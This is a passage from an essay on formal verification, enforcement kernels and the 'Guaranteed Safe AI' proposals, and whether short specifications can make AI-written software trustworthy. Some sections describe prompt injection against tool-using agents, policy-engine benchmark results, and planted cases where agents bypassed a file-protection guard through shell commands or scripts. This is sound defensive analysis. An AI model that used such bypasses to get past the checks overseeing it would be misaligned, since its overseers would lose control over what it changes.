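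AI agents could change this by making new implementations easy to produce. They have ported HTML parsers in an evening, and they could also regenerate a program for every platform or release. How much reading a specification then saves depends on how the team would otherwise update its code. Suppose a program has 10,000 lines and its specification 8,000, and ten releases each change 2% of both. A reviewer of the specification reads 8,000 lines plus ten changes of 160 lines, or 9,600 lines in total. If agents rewrite the whole program for each release, a reviewer of the code has to read all eleven versions, or 110,000 lines, so the specification saves 91% of the reading. If the team edits the program in the ordinary way, a reviewer of the code reads 10,000 lines plus ten changes of 200 lines, or 12,000, and the specification saves 20%. Most of the 91% is therefore reading that is needed only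 because the program is rewritten for every release.

Software that follows a public rule is a better candidate, because the rule is the same for everybody. Every payroll program in a country has to compute the same contributions, but each vendor's programmers now interpret the law for themselves. A formal version of the law could be worth reviewing once even if it were as long as a payroll program, but only if the vendors accept someone else's interpretation. They will want to know who is liable if it is wrong.

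## Proving a small enforcement kernel instead of the whole application

Software with a single implementation can't spread the effort of writing a long specification over several implementations, but it may not need a long one. Some of its most important requirements are short prohibitions, such as that no customer may see another customer's orders. An enforcement kernel is a small component that checks every security-relevant action of the larger program and allows or blocks it according to a policy. It can guarantee these prohibitions even if the rest of the program has many bugs. People review the policy and a machine checks a proof that the kernel applies it, so the rest of the program doesn't need to be specified.

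### The reference monitor

The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. According to the study, this was unsafe because operating systems had 100,000 instructions or more, most of which ran with unrestricted access to memory. A mistake in any of them could let a malicious user take control, and nobody could realistically check them all.

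Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, programs or devices against what the user is authorized to do. The mechanism that implements it must be protected from tampering by programs, check every access (including those by the operating system itself), and be small enough for people to analyze and test thoroughly. Even a verified monitor cannot secure the system if it leaves some accesses unchecked, because an attacker can use those instead.

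Anderson also warned that a monitor does not define security. It confines programs to what somebody has authorized, so the designers still need a separate model of who may do what. The kernel can be small whatever the application does, but the policy it enforces is a specification and is therefore subject to the lower limit on specification size.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would break the policy. He proves that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a program breaks at a definite moment and in a way that no later step can undo.

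One enforceable policy is that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has to remember a single fact:

```
at the start:            file_read = no
on reading a file:       file_read = yes
on sending a message:    if file_read = yes, stop the program
```

A policy that guarantees service to every customer who pays is not enforceable. If the service hasn't arrived yet, it may still come, so the monitor never reaches a moment when it should step in, and stopping the seller's program would not deliver anything. The monitor can forbid the seller to do anything else between payment and delivery, but a seller that simply stops working obeys that rule. Setting a deadline of one hour does create a definite moment of violation. The monitor still can't prevent it, because it can't stop the clock. (Monitors that can also hold back or insert actions can enforce somewhat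 more, for instance by keeping the payment until the service arrives.)

A monitor cannot enforce secrecy because secrecy depends on comparing runs, as in the refinement paradox, and a monitor observes only one. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but that rule also blocks harmless messages.

A program that does nothing satisfies every policy of this kind, so a monitor can guarantee only a partial specification. Schneider also points out that the three lines above depend on what counts as "sending a message". A program may have many ways to send one, some deep in its internals, and the policy has to cover them all.

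### Quark: a browser with a verified kernel

*Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification* (Jang, Tatlock and Lerner, 2012) describes Quark, a web browser built this way. Each tab runs its own copy of WebKit, a large existing browser engine, in a sandbox without access to the network or the disk. The tab can only send requests to the kernel.

Suppose the user opens a tab for google.com and a script on the page requests a connection to mail.google.com. The tab sends the server's name to the kernel, which checks that the server belongs to the tab's domain, opens the connection and hands it over. The tab can't redirect the connection elsewhere. If the script requests a connection to a bank's server, the kernel refuses. The tab can still request a page from the bank through the kernel, but the kernel fetches it without cookies, the stored data that websites use to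 recognize logged-in users, so the tab gets only what the bank would show someone who isn't logged in.

Jang and colleagues proved that this holds even if an attacker completely controls the tab. The tab can't obtain or change another domain's cookies through the kernel, open connections to other domains, influence how the kernel treats other tabs, or falsify the address bar, which the kernel itself writes.

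| Part of Quark | Lines | Why users can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| WebKit | 969,109 | They don't have to, because of the sandbox |
| Other unverified parts | 1,091 | The same |
| Kernel | 859 | Proof |
| Proof | 4,383 | Proof checker |
| Security properties | 142 | Human review |
| Basic operations, such as opening a connection, and their descriptions | 681 | Human review |

People have to judge the 823 lines in the last two rows. Without a proof, they would have to read the kernel and the 538 lines of code for the basic operations, about 1,400 lines in total. The proof therefore saves about 570 lines of reading, while the sandbox saves 969,000. The proof also covers cases that readers of the kernel might miss. Users must also trust the operating system, the sandbox and a compiler. The project took about six person-months, compared with more than 13 person-years for seL4.

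The properties don't cover whether pages look right, so WebKit could show a customer the wrong balance on the bank's own page. They also leave out part of browser security. Under the web's same-origin policy, a page may display an image from another site, but a script on the page may not freely read the image's data. Quark's kernel can check only the request, and WebKit's million lines of code determine what happens to the data afterwards, so Jang and colleagues could not easily verify this rule.

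### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

Stopping a program is not safe if it is steering an aircraft, so the Simplex architecture switches to another controller instead. *S3A* (2012) sums up this approach as "using simplicity to control complexity". A complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple, verified one can always bring it to safety, and a verified decision module chooses between them. The complex controller can be a neural network or even a human pilot, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). In that survey's example, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the simple controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull maneuver.

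*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it meets all safety limits, and as recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine admissible forever from that state. A robot half a meter from a wall and moving toward it at 3 m/s is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one, because it can't stop in time. The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while the state is still recoverable.

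For a robot driving toward a wall, the whole rule fits in three lines. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed, a the greatest possible acceleration, b the braking rate, and t the time between decisions:

```
v2 = v + a*t
if d - t*(v + v2)/2 >= v2*v2 / (2*b):   obey the complex controller
else:                                   brake
```

With a speed v of 3 m/s, maximum acceleration a and braking deceleration b both 2 m/s², and a decision every tenth of a second, the robot could cover 0.31 meters before the next decision and would then need 2.56 meters to stop. It therefore brakes if the wall is closer than 2.87 meters, and a controller of any length can drive it the rest of the time.

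More complicated machines need a larger description of the recoverable states. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a method that uses an ellipsoid and lets the complex controller act as long as the machine's state stays inside it. For a machine with six state variables, an ellipsoid around a fixed center takes 21 numbers. A proof can show that the simple controller keeps the state inside the ellipsoid and that all states inside it are admissible, so reviewers only have to judge the limits that define "admissible", not the 21 numbers.

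The machine is guaranteed never to enter an inadmissible state, provided that its sensors are accurate enough (the perception problem again) and that the decision module and simple controller keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that an operating system crash could stop both in the original design. In a later version described in *S3A*, they run on a separate chip. The guarantee does not require the robot to reach its destination. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps this division, relying on the verified parts for safety and stability and on a controller without guarantees for good performance.

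### Checking a solver's answers

If a program only computes answers, a kernel can check each answer before anyone uses it. The best-developed case is satisfiability solvers. These take a formula about true-or-false variables and look for values that make it true. If a solver finds some, anyone can check them, but if it reports that none exist, there is nothing to look at. Solvers therefore also write a certificate. In this example, lines 1 to 4 are the formula and lines 5 and 6 are the certificate:

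```
1   x or y
2   x or not y
3   not x or y
4   not x or not y
5   x                 because of 1 and 2
6   contradiction     because of 5, 3 and 4
```

If x were false, line 1 would require y to be true and line 2 would require it to be false, so x must be true. Lines 3 and 4 then require contradictory values of y. With the hints on the right, the checker never has to search. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT, a format of this kind, to make checkers simple enough to verify.

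Verifying the solvers themselves works less well. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) explains that verified solvers were much slower than hand-optimized ones, whose low-level code is extremely hard to prove correct. The paper's verified checker handled a 200-terabyte proof. In *Happy Ending* (2024), the solver sent its certificate directly to a verified checker as it ran, which added little time and avoided storing huge files.

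Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents write several such checkers along with their proofs, and no person read the code. The LRAT checker has 7,677 lines of Rust. It guarantees that if it accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution, regardless of the solver's length or bugs. The main specification of this guarantee takes 26 lines, and another 276 lines restate it for the tool that verifies the Rust code. With one thread, the checker is as fast as the fastest unverified one.

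Philipp found five solvers that sometimes report that a solvable problem has no solution, and three proof checkers that accept faulty proofs. One of these checkers, drat-trim, reads −010 as −8 because a leading zero marks base-eight numbers in some programming languages. As a result, it accepts a faulty proof that a solvable formula has no solution.

For richer kinds of question, the specifications get longer:

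| Type of problem | Lines of main specification |
|---|---|
| True-or-false variables | 26 |
| Logic programs with preferences among solutions | 150 |
| Integers, fractions and general functions | 489 |
| Fixed-width and floating-point numbers | 895 |

The specification has to define what a question to the solver means, and floating-point arithmetic has many rules about rounding and special values. But the specification doesn't get longer as the solver grows, so the reviewer of the last row still gains a lot.

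The guarantee also covers only acceptance, so a checker that secretly rejects some valid certificates still satisfies the theorem, as Philipp points out. There was also a gap in the code that prints the result. An early version still passed verification after its two exit commands were swapped, even though it then printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The proof now covers the choice between the two commands, but people still have to trust the few functions that print the verdict.

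This approach depends on answers being easier to check than to find. The two-line specification for sorting is enough to check any sorted result, but the only way to check a delivery fee of €12.50 is to go through the thirteen rows and work it out again.

### Policy engines for AI agents

AI agents act through tools, which are functions that do things such as send an email, make a payment or delete a file. An attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports that with specially written inputs, the agents' plans led to malicious tool calls in 98% of cases. A policy engine acts as a reference monitor by checking every tool call before it runs, whatever made the agent request it.

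The policies in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* restrict files, web addresses and call arguments. Its developers wrote them in Rego, a language for access rules. *ToolGuardian* (2026) uses logic rules that always give the same decision for the same facts, but the paper warns that this does not make the decision right or the policy complete.

*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. It reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, for agents based on two models, Gemma and Llama:

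| Tasks | Successful attacks without checks (Gemma / Llama) | Attacks whose harmful call ran despite the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% / 44.1% | 0% / 0% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% / 59.0% | 0% / 0% |

Across the four groups of tasks, harmful calls that counted as attacks got through only in travel, once with Gemma and twice with Llama. One was an unwanted calendar entry, which got through because the check was weaker than the written rule. In another, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, and the written policy does not forbid this.

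The 0% for banking also omits some payments that attackers' instructions caused. These went to payees the user already knew, and the benchmark doesn't count them as successful attacks. A rule that restricts payments to known payees is short, but it doesn't check whether the user owes them money.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a similar gap in travel bookings. Its policy tracks where data came from but does not enforce the user's criteria for a hotel, such as price and rating. Enforcing them would mean writing down what the user wants from the trip, which is most of the task. The paper also describes an attack in which the agent recommends the attacker's business in its final answer, which the engine cannot block because no tool call takes place.

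Benchmarks with fixed attacks can make a loose policy look good if none of the attacks exploits its gaps. *Sapien* (2026) uses a stricter test, which assumes that the attacker controls the agent and can request any call. A second AI system then searches for a series of calls that the policy allows and that achieves the attacker's goal. This measures the policy, which a reviewer has to approve, rather than the agent's resistance to trickery.

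### A bank transfer and its fee

Suppose a bank has 300,000 lines of software and wants to guarantee that no transfer happens without the account owner's approval. If only the kernel can move money, the policy is short:

```
when the owner approves (account, payee, amount) on the kernel's screen:
    record the approval
when the software requests a transfer (account, payee, amount):
    if there is an unused approval for exactly this: mark it used and pay
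    otherwise: block
```

The kernel has to draw the approval screen itself, for the same reason that Quark's kernel writes the address bar. Otherwise the software outside the kernel could show "€20 to Ana" while requesting approval for €2,000 to someone else. Even then, the policy does not ensure that approved transfers happen, because that would be a guarantee of service, which Schneider describes as unenforceable.

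Suppose the bank also wants to guarantee that it charges the correct fee for each transfer, and that its fee schedule has 60 lines for different currencies, account types and speeds. The kernel can block a wrong fee only if it can work out the correct one, so the policy has to contain all 60 lines, and the reviewer saves no more reading than with the delivery fee. The bank could instead put the fee on the approval screen. Customers would then see every fee before paying it, but a customer who sees €4 would need to know the schedule to notice that it should be €3.

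The approval rule is short because owners decide about their own transfers while the program runs, so the policy doesn't have to specify which of millions of transfers are right. Nobody can determine the right fee, however, without consulting the schedule. A kernel can therefore replace a long specification when someone available knows the answer to each case and considers each request carefully.

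### How policies grow

The five-line approval rule would soon need exceptions in a real bank. Customers expect standing orders to run while they are on holiday. The electricity company chooses the amount of a direct debit, so the policy has to define mandates and limits. Joint accounts need a rule on whether one owner's approval is enough. Courts order seizures that no owner approves. Somebody has to decide and write down each exception, and a mistake in it blocks a legitimate payment or lets through a wrong one.

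Access rights grow in a similar way. Schneider's model of access control has only seven rules for using an object and changing who may use it, but they refer to a table of who has which right. For 1,000 employees and 500 folders, the table has 500,000 yes-or-no entries. If rights depend only on 20 job roles, 10,000 entries and a list of everyone's role are enough, plus one entry for each personal exception. Schneider's rules give whoever creates an object control over it, so many people can each review a small part of the table.

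Exceptions appeared early in Quark. Its rule for connections compares two domain names, but Facebook loads much of its data from fbcdn.net, which fails the comparison. Fetching everything through the kernel was slow, so Jang and colleagues added hand-maintained lists of extra domains for the most popular sites. The rule also relies on Mozilla's list of endings under which people can register names, such as .com and .co.uk. Even so, pages that embed another site's logged-in content do not work properly, and supporting them would need finer rules.

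Philipp's project also measured, on a small scale, how often such rules fail. One rule barred AI agents from changing a specification after its approval. The first version of the guard blocked changes through editing tools, but agents could still change the file with ordinary system commands, and two of three planted violations succeeded. The team then added a list of commands to block, but Philipp notes that a short Python script could still get around it. The four kinds of guard that failed at least once let through 14 of 17 planted violations in total, and blocked all 17 after repairs made for exactly those violations. The verified LRAT checker, by contrast, rejected all five false certificates. The sample is small and the team chose the violations itself, so these numbers are weak evidence about access policies elsewhere. But they fit Schneider's warning that a policy has to cover every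 way of doing what it forbids.

A guard at a lower level needs fewer rules. If the operating system denies the agents' account permission to write to the approved files, the write fails whichever command or script they use. But the operating system's rules can only refer to files and accounts, and Schneider notes that policies written in those terms often only roughly approximate what people want. The operating system can keep a program from changing the file that holds the fee schedule, but it can't check whether the program charged the right fee.

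## What the floor means for guaranteeing AI-written software by reviewing specifications

An enforcement kernel limits what AI-written software can do, but several researchers also hope for a proof that the software does what people asked for. People could then read the specification instead of the code.

### What the proposals leave for people to review

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI should act on the world only through programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. Hardware would block all other programs. Making such a program means discovering the algorithm or knowledge it needs, writing the specification, writing the code, and finding the proof. AI would do most of this work, but people would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them make it complete. AI would not be allowed to write the proof checker, but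 people could do so with little work, since the checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls this division of labor "vericoding".

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) covers physical systems as well as software. It combines a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, with a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least limits the probability that it doesn't. The paper ranks specifications from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express. At level 5, AI assembles a specification from parts that people have audited. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every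 situation. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect written specifications to make democratic oversight easier, because regulators and other outsiders can examine and dispute them.

The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which has since moved toward software. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), a programme director describes cancelling a selection round for one part of the programme and widening another from controlling physical machines to verifying software and hardware in general. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* (May 2026) describes plans for open-source tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified products. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency changed course because frontier AI has advanced so quickly, and it will apply these tools to cybersecurity.

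Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification mainstream by taking over its most laborious part, writing the proofs. By 2009, the seL4 team had spent 20 person-years on 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, about half a working day per line of code. A language model can safely write such proofs because the proof checker rejects any nonsense it invents. Kleppmann thinks people will eventually look at AI-written code as rarely as they now look at the machine code a compiler produces. De Moura (2026), the creator of the proof assistant Lean, agrees, and argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that specification becomes the core engineering discipline once AI takes over implementation.

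These proposals share an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI will make proofs cheap.
2. A program's specification is much shorter than the program.
3. People can tell whether a specification is right.
4. People can therefore vouch for a program after reading only its specification.

The prediction that proofs will become easy to produce is already partly true, since AI agents have verified a fast certificate checker and a small operating system. Proof checkers are also becoming more trustworthy. Lean (2026) lists independent versions of Lean's checker written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. A disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

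The evidence that specifications are much shorter than programs is thinner. Kleppmann compares the specification with the proof, which is vastly harder to write, but nobody would review the proof by reading it. seL4's specification is more than half as long as its C code. De Moura says that writing a specification is easier than writing the optimized implementation, but this comparison also favors the specification, because optimized code is much longer than clean code. The analogy with compilers has a similar weakness. Programmers can ignore machine code because they read the source code instead, and the source code still has to state everything the program should do.

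### Algorithms, rules, old programs and learned behavior

For algorithms, specifications are much shorter than programs. De Moura gives an example of a one-sentence requirement that would also expose a flaw that testers and reviewers would miss. Suppose an AI rewrites an encryption library, and one branch in the new code depends on bits of the secret key. The library passes every test, but an attacker who measures its running time can learn something about the key. The requirement is that no branch or memory access may depend on the key, and no one could prove that this code meets it.

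A short specification can also be too hard to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Given the rules, "never turn a won position into a draw or a loss" specifies excellent play in one line. Nobody knows a practical program that meets this specification, so there is none to prove correct, and people who want a strong chess program have to measure how often it wins.

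For programs that mostly apply rules, a specification saves reviewers much less reading. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI system that divides a data center's computing power among customers according to business agreements, legal limits and security rules. If the center has 400 customers and each has negotiated 15 terms of its own, the specification must contain all 6,000 terms, and so must any program that honors them. The specification can still leave out the method for finding a good allocation.

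Old programs are harder still, because often nobody has written down what they should do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing insecure old software with verified versions. The specification would be the old code's "intended function", which AI would infer from the code and refine with the people who depend on it. But code shows only what a program does. If an invoicing program rounds every total down, you can't tell from the code whether somebody chose that rule or made a mistake. People may not agree on what the program should do, as Dodds found with PDF. The specification shrinks to one line only if users accept the old behavior with all its bugs. According to de Moura, AWS used AI to modernize 40 million lines of COBOL, an old language for business software, for Toyota. A reviewer couldn't realistically read all of that, so accepting the old behavior may be reasonable in such cases.

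Learned behavior has the weakest specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a medical agent that must "precisely diagnose diseases" from a patient's symptoms. A checker can't use this requirement without a definition of a correct diagnosis for each combination of symptoms. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid neural networks in deployed systems by having AI turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. This would make it easier to prove things about a pedestrian detector, but it would not supply the missing definition of a pedestrian. The new code might also be very long, since it would have to contain everything the network has learned. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize the problem and recommend specifying the whole vehicle where nobody can specify its parts.

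### An estimate of review time

Published advice on code inspection mostly recommends reading between 100 and 500 lines an hour. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read a 6,000-line specification, about the length of SibylFS, in 30 hours, which is less than a working week. The C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote is 100,000 lines long and would take 500 hours to read. The agents wrote it in two weeks, so more than six people would have to read full time to keep up with them.

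This comparison depends on what else the reviewer could have read. Suppose, as a guess, that the program has a clean version of 10,000 lines and that a line of logic takes three times as long to read as a line of code.

| Text | Lines | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, read as fast as code | 6,000 | 30 |
| Clean implementation | 10,000 | 50 |
| Specification, read three times as slowly | 6,000 | 90 |
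| Production program | 100,000 | 500 |

Reading the specification takes less time than reading the production program, even if a line of specification takes 16 times as long to read as a line of code. But it takes longer than reading the clean implementation once that ratio passes 1.7. A different reading speed would change the hours but not these ratios.

De Moura recommends using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and having AI prove that a fast version is equivalent to it. With the numbers above, this cuts the review from 500 hours to 50. It doesn't shorten the review of the data center's 6,000 terms, because the code that applies them is already about as simple as it can be.

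An hourly reading rate is also a poor guide to how many mistakes a reader finds. For specifications written in logic, it leaves out the time spent looking up library definitions. Omissions are an even bigger problem, because the rate counts only the lines that are there. To notice that a delivery-fee table has no rule for islands, a reviewer has to think about the customers rather than the text.

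### How often specifications are wrong

There doesn't seem to be a reliable general figure for the number of mistakes in a specification. As a rough guide, the TCP specification of about 9,000 lines had 20 known problems left, or roughly two per thousand lines. At that rate, a specification of 6,000 lines would have about 13. The true number in the TCP specification was probably higher, because the tests could not show where it was too loose. But TCP is unusually messy, and a specification for a new and simpler system might have far fewer mistakes.

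A verified system can also fail for reasons other than a wrong specification. Three of the four bugs in FSCQ and Yxv6, for example, lay outside what the proofs covered. A reviewer therefore has to check what the proof covers as well as whether the specification is right.

Sometimes the mistake is in the verification itself. De Moura reports that researchers who verified Rabia, a protocol that lets several computers agree on a result, found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of it. Two tools had failed to reveal the inconsistency. Inconsistencies can be serious because a checker will accept a proof of anything if the assumptions contradict each other.

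AI can add conditions that nobody requested. De Moura explains that the AI chose the one-gigabyte limit in the theorem about lean-zip because it was enough to finish the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. Someone who skims the theorem may miss the limit and use the library to compress a three-gigabyte backup. The library may well handle the backup correctly, but no proof guarantees it.

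In *SWE-Proof*, agents did better when given correct specifications but not when they wrote their own, so they apparently aren't yet good at finding the right specification. An agent that misunderstands an issue probably writes the same misunderstanding into the specification, and the proof then succeeds even though the code is wrong. The result is indirect evidence, though, because a correct specification wouldn't help either if it only repeated what the agent already knew.

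Mistakes in specifications also become more dangerous as AI systems become more capable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for what people want, such as a measurable substitute for "harm", can work well in ordinary situations but fail once a system optimizes for it. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. The same reasoning applies to any property the specification leaves out.

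### Making the review easier

People who know that specifications can be long and faulty have suggested several ways to reduce the work.

Reviewers could read only what has changed. If a release alters 2% of a 6,000-line specification, the reviewer has 120 lines to read, which takes 36 minutes at the speed assumed above. The seL4 team's change to make its specification deterministic was of this size. But someone still has to do the first review, and a small edit can have distant effects. Changing the definition of "island" in the delivery-fee table might alter the price of thousands of orders without touching the row about islands. Reviewers therefore need to see which behavior changed as well as which lines. A tool can often find examples by searching for orders to which the old and new specifications assign different fees.

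Another suggestion is to test the specification by running it or trying to prove things about it. De Moura argues that attempting a proof exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof gets stuck on them. He describes Veil, a tool for verifying protocols that run across many computers. When a property doesn't hold, Veil produces a concrete sequence of events that violates it, which is much easier to understand than a failed proof. But a proof gets stuck only if the program and the specification disagree. If both contain the same mistake, somebody has to look at an example and recognize that the result is wrong.

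The delivery-fee table has 12 conditions before its final row, and they form 66 pairs. Checking one order for each possible pair, to see whether the right condition takes priority, would take about an hour at a minute per order. Reading the thirteen rows takes only a few minutes, but a reader could easily miss that a chilled order to an island costs 12.50.

AI could also explain specifications to people who can't read logic, as de Moura proposes. Kleppmann sees a risk that the translation will lose subtleties, but he considers it manageable. However, a proof checker can't confirm that an English explanation is faithful. The explanation must also include every rule that people are meant to approve, which would take about thirteen sentences for the delivery-fee table. A shorter summary, such as "delivery costs 4.90 with some exceptions", would let people approve the table without knowing what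 the exceptions are.

AI may be more useful as a critic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticize them, and find cases in which two candidates differ. Suppose two AI systems separately translate 200 rules from English into logic, and each gets 5% of them wrong. If their mistakes are independent, at least one translation will be wrong for about 20 rules, and both will be wrong for only 0.5 rules on average. People could then examine about 20 disagreements instead of 200 rules, though the specification would be no shorter.

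The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the two systems make mistakes independently. If half of each system's ten mistakes come from ambiguous sentences that mislead both in the same way, the systems will agree on five wrong rules, and comparing them won't reveal the errors. Two systems trained on much the same text may well share mistakes. De Moura argues that the company that supplies the AI shouldn't also supply the verification, because it would have a conflict of interest. The same argument applies to an AI that explains or criticizes a specification.

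The last suggestion is to prove a few important properties instead of complete correctness. Tegmark and Omohundro call it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That requirement is short, but it relies on a definition of "valid" that has to cover forgotten passwords, lost phones, and employees who left last week. Each of these cases is a possible way in for an attacker, and Tegmark and Omohundro list password resets and the transfer of accounts to new devices among the things that need protection.

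They also give an example of a failure that the property would not prevent. They write that for 15 years the code guarding US nuclear missiles against unauthorized launch was 00000000. A lock proven to open only for the correct code would still have opened for anyone who tried eight zeros.

Such properties are still worth proving. De Moura would like a version of the database SQLite with proofs that a crash during a write can't corrupt the data and that nobody reads a half-finished transaction. A reviewer could understand both requirements quickly, and testers can't try a crash at every possible moment. But the database could meet both and still return the wrong rows for a query.

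### Software that acts on the physical world

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to several critics, including Andrew Dickson, who wrote *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson's main objection would stand even if every specification were short. A proof is about a mathematical model, and nobody has models of human bodies, societies or minds accurate enough to guarantee what an AI system will do to them. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting how a new virus behaves in a human body. Dickson adds that a customer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes.

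Ammann, who also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. In her example, the model specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which is enough to prove that it meets a safety rule requiring less than 60. A loose model can also be much shorter than an exact one, just as a loose specification can omit the mechanism behind an open choice.

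However, a model can be too loose for proving a safety rule. If the rule requires less than 45 degrees, the proof fails, even if the real temperature never exceeds 40. In the discussion below Ammann's essay, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible for the systems in question. Another commenter asks how anyone would construct one for human psychology, which Ammann's temperature example doesn't show. A model that allows every way people might react to a chatbot would probably be sound, but we could prove hardly any safety rules about the chatbot from it.

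Even a small error in the model weakens the guarantee if a system runs for long enough. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − e)^n. With one error in 10,000 steps and ten steps per second, the guaranteed probability falls to 37% after 17 minutes. The real system may do much better, because many errors in the model have no dangerous consequences, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

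Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup when the world model turns out to be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitoring but remarks that it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee" but a weaker one of the method, because a proof that depends on an assumption is more useful if something checks the assumption.

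In the same discussion, Omohundro responds to the DNA synthesis example by saying that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the allowed sequences, and a small verified gatekeeper would stop the synthesis machine from making anything else. This largely avoids Dickson's problem with the model of the human body, because the proof only has to cover the machine and its gatekeeper. But the example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro also co-wrote, includes an AI agent that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a limit, and that verification would require the biological model.

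The list of allowed sequences is itself a long specification. The rule "make only what is on the list" takes one line, and a program that applies it takes a few more. But if the list has 10,000 sequences, the board has to judge each one, and the gatekeeper will not detect a mistake about any of them. A researcher with a new vaccine would also have to wait for the board's approval, although the board could shorten the list by approving whole families of sequences that it understands well.

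Hatfield-Dodds is more favorable toward verified software than toward verified effects on the physical world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he broadly supports using AI to build formally verified tools, but says this cannot replace other work on AI safety. ARIA's turn toward software and cybersecurity fits his view, whatever the agency's reasons. A program's surroundings are often other programs, which people can describe exactly if they have the code. The world model is then much less of a problem, and people mainly have to judge the specification.
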